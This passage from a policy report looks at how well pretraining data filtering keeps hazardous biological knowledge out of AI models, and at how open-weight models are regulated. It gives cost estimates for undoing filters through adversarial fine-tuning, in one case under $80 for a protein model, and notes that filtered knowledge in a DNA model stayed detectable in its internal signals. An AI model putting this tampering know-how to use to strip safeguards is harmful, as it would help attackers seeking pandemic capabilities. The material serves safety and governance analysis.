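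Developers may be able to do more during pretraining than withhold text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in, but they both filtered out medical text and repeatedly pushed the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. The resulting one-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Stronger suppression also makes the model worse at predicting the text it is supposed to learn from, although this trade-off was more favourable in larger models.

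### Putting hazardous knowledge in a removable part

With filtering, a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge only to vetted researchers has to pretrain two models, which is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one. For each hazardous subject, GRAM adds a small module to the model's layers. During training, the virology module always learns from virology text, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of the model's virology-specific knowledge.

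Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens divided among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With different modules switched on, the single model performed about as well as five separately filtered ones, which took five times as much computation to train.

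GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in any real collection of web text. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data and measured how well each model predicted text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the GRAM model did only as well as one that had completed 60%. A filter leaves unlabelled virology papers in the data, and the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, a module that has begun to specialise in virology seems to absorb the unlabelled papers too, though Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that this explains the difference.

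The measure behind the 60% figure overstates how much hazardous knowledge remains, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary scientific English, which the model is meant to know. It also doesn't show whether the model would be useful to an attacker. For cybersecurity, it measures how well the model predicts research papers, which is a very different task from breaking into a network.

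For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules from the published file, because anyone who downloaded it could switch a disabled module back on.

Roland and colleagues found that deleting modules resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. However, their attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited attacker, and they would expect one with more data or computation to recover some of the removed capability. They also don't know how further training to follow instructions or refuse requests would affect the separation.

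### Larger models and missing knowledge

Filtering seems to create a bigger gap in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in medicine, and Roland and colleagues found it in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because a small model progresses in any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model goes on to learn the details of the subject, which the filter removes. They also found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but this is partly because the test kept the amount of fine-tuning text the same while the models and their training data grew.

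Commenters on O'Brien's summary objected that a more capable model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge it never read from general physics and chemistry, together with hints in news and fiction. Preventing that would mean removing the science or the reasoning ability that makes the model useful. The trend with size is some evidence against the objection, since the larger models did not fill in the missing subject by themselves. But these studies mostly measured how well models predict text, and none of their models had more than 5 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 600 times as many, and nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at that size.

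## What it costs to restore filtered capabilities

Most results on filtering come from comparisons with other safeguards, in which filtering does well. But a safeguard that takes ten times as much effort to undo as another may still be easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result, describing 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens as "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware and expertise to run thousands.

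The recovery cost of a filter is the compute or money needed to raise a filtered model's score to that of an unfiltered one. The most detailed measurements come from models trained on biological sequences instead of text. These models are small enough for researchers to pretrain many versions, and developers typically release their weights.

### Protein models without viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by guessing hidden letters from the visible ones. Researchers can then use it to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein.

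Maiwald and colleagues, whose study AISI published in October 2026, pretrained 23 such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. All of them copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. For each size, the researchers trained one model on the full collection of about 50 million proteins and others on filtered versions of it. The filters were nested, so each one removed everything that the narrower ones did:

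| Proteins removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |

At 3 billion weights, they used only the two broadest filters.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and that the effect grew with model size. Removing all viruses from the training data raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.173 nats in the largest. Error on other proteins never changed by more than 0.008 nats.

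They also compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest. With all viruses filtered out, the gain from the same increase in size was only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. A third test, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, gave a similar result.

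The damage was very uneven, however. In the largest model, about three quarters of it fell on one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. At 650 million weights, removing all viruses from the training data raised the error by 0.361 nats on most human-infecting viruses, but by only 0.070 on viruses from official control lists of dangerous pathogens. A filter can only prevent skill the model would otherwise have gained, and even without the filter these models were not very good at many viruses. A regulator who saw only the average would therefore overestimate how much the filter reduced the model's skill on the pathogens that matter most.

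### Restoring the loss for under $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had missed. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered one took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. (One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations.) To convert this to money, they assumed an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip that can do up to 989 trillion calculations per second, running at 34% of that speed and costing $4 an hour. For the upper figure:

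24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours

20 hours × $4 ≈ $79

The lower figure is about 12 hours and $47. By the same conversion, pretraining the model would cost roughly $19,000, so undoing the filter took at most 0.4% of the pretraining compute. If the rental price were doubled or the chip were half as efficient, undoing the filter would still cost less than $160.

The same assumptions give these costs for the broadest filter at each size:

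| Weights | Predicting viral proteins | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | No clear loss to recover |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | No clear loss to recover |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. The middle column also describes the group of viral proteins on which performance took longest to recover. At 650 million weights, restoring performance on control-listed viruses cost about $4–6.

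An attacker who restored a model's performance on viral proteins would lose little performance on other proteins. As the 650-million-weight models recovered, they closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins, while their error on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats.

"Recovery" here means reaching the unfiltered model's original score, which does not guarantee that a restored model will keep up when both get the same extra training. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the restored and unfiltered 3-billion-weight models further on laboratory measurements, the two finished within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations. A filtered model that had not been restored finished 0.063 lower.

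The $79 covers one successful run. It excludes failed attempts, staff time and the work of collecting the sequences, so a real attacker would spend more. But the researchers tried only one kind of tampering and think cheaper ones may exist. They show that the filter adds very little cost for someone who has the data, but they don't claim that the restored models are dangerous, because no benchmark connects these scores to real harm.

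### Why larger models cost more to restore

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover filtered capabilities, which they had not expected. Larger models improved faster during fine-tuning, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they still needed more data to catch up. Larger models also use more compute per token.

The need for more data and the higher compute per token seem to have mattered at different model sizes. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, the compute needed for recovery rose at least ninefold while the compute per token rose only about fourfold, so the larger model must also have needed more data. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the compute needed for recovery rose by a factor of three to six and the compute per token by 4.1, so the rise in compute per token could explain the whole increase.

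The larger protein models needed more fine-tuning, as a proportion of pretraining, to recover the filtered capabilities. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, larger models seem to have needed proportionally less.

Both teams measured fine-tuning as a proportion of pretraining, and much of their disagreement may come from how much pretraining they gave each model. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, as developers normally do, whereas every protein model was trained on the same 315 billion tokens. If a model ten times larger needs three times as much fine-tuning text, the proportion falls by 70% when the pretraining text also grows tenfold, but triples when the pretraining text stays the same. The attacker pays the same for fine-tuning in both cases, so the absolute cost is the better measure for a standard.

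The amount of pretraining probably also affects how much it takes, in absolute terms, to restore a filtered capability. Among the models with 650 million weights, the gap between the unfiltered model and the most broadly filtered one grew from 0.058 nats early in pretraining to 0.147 at the end. Maiwald and colleagues trained for less than a third as long as ESM-2's developers did, and they expect longer training would have increased the effect of filtering.

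All 23 models also share one design, and the study's budget allowed only one training run for each combination of size and filter. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end with different scores, and a single run can't show how much they differ. The study's significance tests cover variation between proteins, not between runs. The rise in cost is probably real, since it appears on two different tests and over several sizes, but the exact multiples could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

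Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. As a rough guide, if the amount of fine-tuning data stayed the same, compute would rise in proportion to the number of weights. Restoring a model about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,000 times larger than their largest, would then cost about $79,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but it is a small part of the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed when it tampered with gpt-oss. Nobody has measured whether costs found in small protein models carry over to large text models.

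### Two attempts on a released DNA model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its pretraining data, and two research groups have tested how robust this filtering is in the 7-billion-parameter version.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval. Its three parts measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

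Researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. When the held-back virus was another species of the same genus, the model learned to predict it about as well as harmless DNA from its pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, which costs about $3 at $4 an hour. When they held back a whole genus, the fine-tuning transferred much less. In one virus family, a longer run improved predictions by about 20%, but they were still worse than for harmless DNA. In the other family, predictions did not improve significantly.

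Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116, raised the agreement between its mutation predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered ESM-2 model. But Wei and colleagues got nearly the same agreement without any fine-tuning, by reading the model's internal signals instead of its normal output. For virulence, too, fine-tuning added little to what those signals already contained. Some of this knowledge had apparently remained in the model despite the filter, though ordinary tests did not detect it.

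An agreement of 0.16 is still weak. Wei and colleagues describe Evo 2's abilities as limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes", and they don't conclude that filtering is useless.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They then tested how well each version predicted 12 human viruses that neither had seen:

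| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the unseen viruses |
|---|---|
| As released | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 3.55 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next letter, and lower is better. Since DNA has four letters, random guessing scores 4. Even the best version was not far from guessing, and its advantage over the control was not statistically significant.

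A second test gave a clearer sign of recovery. Black and colleagues tested whether each version could tell which mutations would help an unseen virus escape the immune system. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5, and the other two did no better than chance. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so it would be the better choice for that task alone, but Black and colleagues point out that one fine-tuned general model might help with many tasks they didn't test. Because they lacked computing power, they had also shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

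Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so their results show that fine-tuning restores some capability, but not how much of the original loss it recovers. The protein study is stronger evidence of how much fine-tuning recovers because its filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their data.

Filtering can also fail without any fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites tests in which ESM3, another filtered protein model, reconstructed hazardous proteins from incomplete prompts in a large fraction of attempts. Scientists had already described these proteins, so the tests don't show that the model could design new ones.

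### Is data the bottleneck?

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of the attack on the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They interpret the reported 17 hours as the total for four separate fine-tuning runs, which means one run takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. How fully that run restores the missing knowledge is disputed, but even several times as much fine-tuning would be cheap.

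The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues had argued that getting it may be the main obstacle. They fine-tuned their models on 24,453 documents from the makers of the WMDP benchmark, who reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good fine-tuning collection might take significant expert help and cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would be hundreds of times the cost of the computing. They add that truly dangerous text could be harder to assemble than WMDP's, which its makers deliberately kept fairly harmless.

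This argument fails for the protein models. Most of the relevant viral sequences are already public, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of collecting them. A protein model also learns directly from the sequences, so nobody has to write explanations of them or pay an expert to check those explanations. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes more generally that filtering an open-weight biological model slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them if the data is public.

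The argument is more plausible for knowledge that is scattered, unpublished or hard to verify. Teaching a language model how to get a difficult laboratory procedure to work would require text that explains it correctly, and much of that know-how may never have been written down.

Even then, there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The $200,000 paid for test questions as well as text, so it overstates the cost of the text alone. A well-funded attacker could afford the full amount and then share the results with people who could not. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

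Researchers in this field already protect their data. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, and Black and colleagues left details out of their methods and did not publish their code. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the data they filtered out.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried his paper had made filtering look better than it is. He still thinks filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, but he now considers it insufficient for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. The paper had reported both weaknesses, but he thinks it should have emphasized them more.

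O'Brien also withdrew the paper's argument that a model adds little for an attacker who can already find the hazardous documents, saying it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He can write code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who has the right papers and can understand them might still benefit greatly from a capable model that works through them.

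The same development also makes lack of skill less of a barrier. Maiwald and colleagues mention that some attackers may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, and GovAI lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models as one way language models add to the risk. If an agent can do the technical work, evaluators setting an attacker budget can no longer assume that an unskilled attacker is weak.

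O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and cites Moonshot's publicity for Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible example. One reader replied that they had seen few open-weight developers say much about filtering. Both could be right, since a developer could do little filtering and still advertise it. O'Brien wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning the filtered subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt. He expects this to require new science, because more aggressive filtering would not be enough as models improve.

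### Controlling the data instead

If fine-tuning is cheap and the weights are public, the data is one of the few things left to control. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling newly created data on pathogens. They reason that computing power and code are widely available, while new biological data takes money and expertise to produce. Maiwald is an author of both this proposal and the Evo 2 study by Black and colleagues.

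Their scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
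| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses worse | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar users from exporting the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data, so nobody could release such a model openly.

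An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules in the United States. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, whereas many existing American research rules apply only to those with government money. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. During a serious outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

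The scheme doesn't cover data that is already public, so it would not have prevented anyone from restoring the protein models for $79. Its value depends on whether the most dangerous future abilities require data that doesn't exist yet, such as new measurements of how particular mutations change a virus. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they do, but acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If models can learn enough from sequences, the scheme's levels would need revision.

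The experiments give the proposal some support. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families from the training data mainly hurt a model's predictions for those families, and Wei and colleagues found that what Evo 2 learned about one genus transferred poorly to another. These models seem to need data on the particular viruses concerned, so controlling data about a newly discovered family might keep open models weak on that family, at least until someone publishes the data elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

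Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that data controls could make open release easier. If attackers can't get the data they need for adversarial fine-tuning, a developer has less reason to keep a model's weights private. Someone testing a filtered model against a capability ceiling could then justify leaving the controlled data out of the attacker budget, which would give the model a better chance of passing.

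## What laws, codes and company policies require

Most laws and codes on advanced AI require developers to have a process for managing risk. Few limit what a model can do, and even fewer cover what happens after a user modifies it. How strict a text is for an open-weight release depends on whether it sets a limit, which version of the model must stay within it, and whether the text requires data filtering. Legal force also matters, since some of the most demanding texts are voluntary or still drafts.

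### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help developers meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

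The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes close to requiring a capability limit measured after tampering. Each signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The signatory must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

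This is an outcome standard, but each developer chooses its own threshold (T in the earlier formula), and the Code governs how it makes and justifies that choice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A signatory could therefore withhold its biology threshold from outside reviewers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, as long as it showed the threshold to the AI Office.

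#### Which version counts

Under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A developer can't rely on a zero score from a model that refuses every question, because the version without refusals generally has to meet the standard too.

Several other provisions support this reading:

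- Safeguards must hold up well enough against deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning or tricking the model with prompts, and the developer must judge this in light of how it plans to release the model.
- Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Fine-tuning is one of the methods listed.
- The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test whether attackers can get around it.
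- When developers identify risks, they have to consider how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails.

Under these provisions, a developer would struggle to justify releasing a dangerous model's weights by citing refusal training, because users can remove it so cheaply. The developer would need to show either that the model stays under its ceiling without refusals, which is roughly what OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss, or that a stronger safeguard survives fine-tuning.

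The main gap is that no budget is defined for an attacker who downloads published weights and fine-tunes them. The Code does define an attacker for the theft of unreleased weights. Developers protecting those weights must plan for outsiders roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For published weights, one developer could assume a skilled amateur with a single machine and another a team with a seven-figure budget. Both could argue that they had matched the relevant attackers, and the same model might pass at one company and fail at the other.

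#### Two comparisons with existing models

The tiers are absolute thresholds, but Samwald and colleagues also included two marginal tests. Under the first, a developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is sensible because a thief would gain little.

The second test lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that is as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no known difference between the two models that could materially raise it. The Code counts the way a developer releases a model as a source of risk, so a hosted model would be a poor reference for an open-weight one with the same scores.

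#### Filtering as an example

Data filtering comes first in the Code's list of example safeguards, but signatories don't have to use it. The list also includes refusal training, monitoring, and withholding a model's weights at first.

The Code's example of filtering is removing data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer. *Deep Ignorance* concludes that filtering works for precise knowledge and fails for tendencies, so the drafters seem to have chosen a less promising use than removing hazardous knowledge.

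#### After the weights are public

Some of the Code's remedies are less effective when the developer no longer controls the model. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but it can't recall files that people have downloaded. The developer must also update its risk report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools. If someone else published a much more dangerous version of an open-weight model, a new report would inform the AI Office but wouldn't affect the copies in use. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on the assessment before release.

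### Open models and their modifiers under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts developers from some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer of a leading open-weight model therefore has the same duties to assess and reduce severe risks as a developer of a closed one.

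The Act presumes that an open model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Safety and Security chapter's drafters said in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website that they had assumed only about 5–15 developers would have these duties.

gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training on H100s. At the peak speed used in the earlier cost estimates, that gives:

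2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ calculations

Real training runs are well below peak speed, so the true figure was probably even lower. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. Unless it did so, the rules that come closest to requiring a tampering test would not cover the only widely downloaded model of 2025 with a published one. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do after tampering, and it becomes less reliable as developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

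The Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, and its recitals count direct download as a way of putting a model on the market. Moonshot and Z.ai therefore have the same duties as a European developer if their models qualify.

#### People who change a model

Someone who modifies a model can become its "provider", the Act's term for the party with the legal duties. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

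Almost nobody who tampers with a model will come near the threshold of a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be 700,000 chip-hours, or about $2.1 million at $3 per chip-hour. The heaviest fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours, though on a much smaller model. In the protein experiments, undoing the filter on the largest model took at most 0.4% of the original compute.

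The threshold makes sense for ordinary users. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records should not have to produce a developer's safety documentation, and a criminal would ignore the requirement anyway. But the threshold means that only the original developer has duties under these rules that could cover most modified versions, and the developer can act only before release.

#### Enforcement and older models

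The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. The later deadline covers DeepSeek R1 but not DeepSeek V4-Pro.

GPAI Safeguards, a website about the Code, reports that Meta refused to sign it. Meta must still comply with the Act for any model that qualifies, but it has to show compliance another way.

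The Act requires developers to document how they curated their training data, including any cleaning or filtering, and to give the AI Office this documentation on request, but it does not require them to filter the data. The open-source exemption removes the documentation duty for open models, except those with systemic risk. If a model from a developer like Moonshot has systemic risk, the AI Office can therefore ask what the developer removed from the training data.

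### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 is also binding. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, its core requirement is that each large developer publish and implement a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover independent assessment, internal governance, incident response and the protection of unreleased weights.

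The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan, so a small company could release a very capable open-weight model without publishing a plan.

Under SB 53, developers describe their own capability thresholds and must follow the plans they publish, but the law sets no capability ceiling. It covers open releases because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. Each developer decides whether to apply its thresholds before or after tampering. If a developer promises in its published plan to test fine-tuned versions, that promise becomes enforceable, so a developer that commits to more careful testing takes on a stricter legal duty than one that promises little.

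The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model's added risk is therefore judged against sources such as libraries and websites, not earlier open-weight models. This avoids the problem in the invented example of models A to D, where each release made the next one easier to justify. It doesn't fully solve the problem of measuring added risk, since a model can help people understand and use information that is already public.

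New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to an outcome standard. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the final law instead follows California in requiring developers to publish plans. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois's legislature has also passed a bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

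*A view from DC*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as common features of the three state frameworks. None of the frameworks requires filtering. They cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, which might worry a small laboratory but is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

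Federal guidance is voluntary. AI 800-1, draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that developers estimate the risk of misuse before deployment and test whether attackers could bypass their safeguards. It sets no fixed limit on capabilities, and developers may choose other safeguards instead of filtering.

### The White House review

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led the White House to prepare a voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the review would not apply to open-weight models. They cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, which was not yet public. The reported exemption covered open models generally, though the review was to focus on American developers' most advanced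 products.

The exemption came soon after the open letter that Nvidia organised in July. The letter's first 25 signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery. The letter did not necessarily cause the exemption, since a government might exempt open models simply because the best closed ones are more capable.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, rejects another argument for the exemption, that testing an open model's guardrails is pointless because attackers can remove them, sometimes within minutes. The article recounts how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make a dangerous virus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but this doesn't show whether the answer was useful.

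The argument is a sound objection to testing only the released version, but it isn't a good reason to exempt open models altogether, because reviewers could remove the guardrails themselves and measure the capabilities that remain. The exemption also need not prevent government testing. CAISI, part of NIST, assessed Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July, before the weights came out.

### Bills before Congress

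Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, developed from a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. That draft would have required large developers to be audited twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and would have restricted state laws for three years. According to Transformer, Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it contains no general capability ceiling for models, either as released or after modification.

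*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes a public register of frontier developers and a duty to report certain incidents even when they cause no harm. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its own developer, and loss of control over a model. This reporting would be much less informative for open-weight models, because nobody needs authorisation to use published weights and a developer usually can't see what a downloaded copy is doing.

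Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Of the three proposals, it is the most natural place for a capability limit measured after tampering, because a regulator could make approval depend on a test of the modified model. The bill's reported terms do not specify whether the regulator would judge the original or the modified model.

#### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

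The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and the outline had become a discussion draft by early December. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Transformer, it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

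None of these terms prohibits developers from publishing weights, though two could discourage it. The claim that the draft would end open release therefore overstates their effect.

The first is liability, since a developer might have to pay for harm done by a copy it can neither monitor nor correct. The effect would depend on whether "unintended actions" include those of a model that somebody else has retrained. If they do, few developers may be willing to release a capable model. If liability ends when another person deliberately removes the safeguards, the burden is much lighter.

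The second is the power to stop dangerous models in an emergency. With an open-weight model, the government could use this power effectively only before release. Officials who took the danger seriously would therefore need to act earlier and on less evidence than with a hosted model.

The sponsors' announcement does not mention open weights or answer the claim directly. Jacobs comes closest when she describes the emergency power as "targeted" and reserved for serious and immediate danger. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, so they could still define how liability applies to modified models.

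Separate negotiations in the Senate had produced no published text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters associated with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It could therefore miss an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, even one that would have been at the frontier when the senators began drafting.

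### Developers' own policies

Company policies are voluntary unless a law such as SB 53 requires the company to follow them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set an outcome threshold called High. OpenAI applied this threshold to gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning and used data filtering as an additional safeguard.

The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework is also based on outcomes. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that Meta requires safeguards only if a model has every "enabling capability" an attacker would need to carry out a particular threat. OpenAI and Anthropic may act when only some of those capabilities are present, so the same model could trigger safeguards at one company but not at another.

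Meta's rule is easier to defend for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. Suppose an attack requires four abilities and the released model has three. A user might add the fourth by fine-tuning the model, connecting it to a specialised tool or combining it with another model. Meta's framework reduces this problem by providing for tests that take account of tools an attacker might use, and would reduce it further if the tests also covered the fine-tuning that a capable attacker could afford.

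The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is stricter about which version of a model to assess, because it covers any capability a well-resourced attacker could extract. But it sets no numerical thresholds, so a developer could follow its method and still have no limit to compare the result with.

Thinking Machines Lab has proposed releasing models in stages. According to SmarterX, its plan begins with monitored access through the developer's servers and ends with open weights, and access widens only when the evidence supports it. Developers can learn from the early stages how people try to misuse a model, but they learn less about what someone could do by fine-tuning it in private, so they still need to test for tampering before releasing the weights.

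### How the requirements compare

| Text | Status | Limit on capability | Version that must meet it | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Duty to reduce systemic risk, with no fixed ceiling | Not specified | Documentation required, filtering not |
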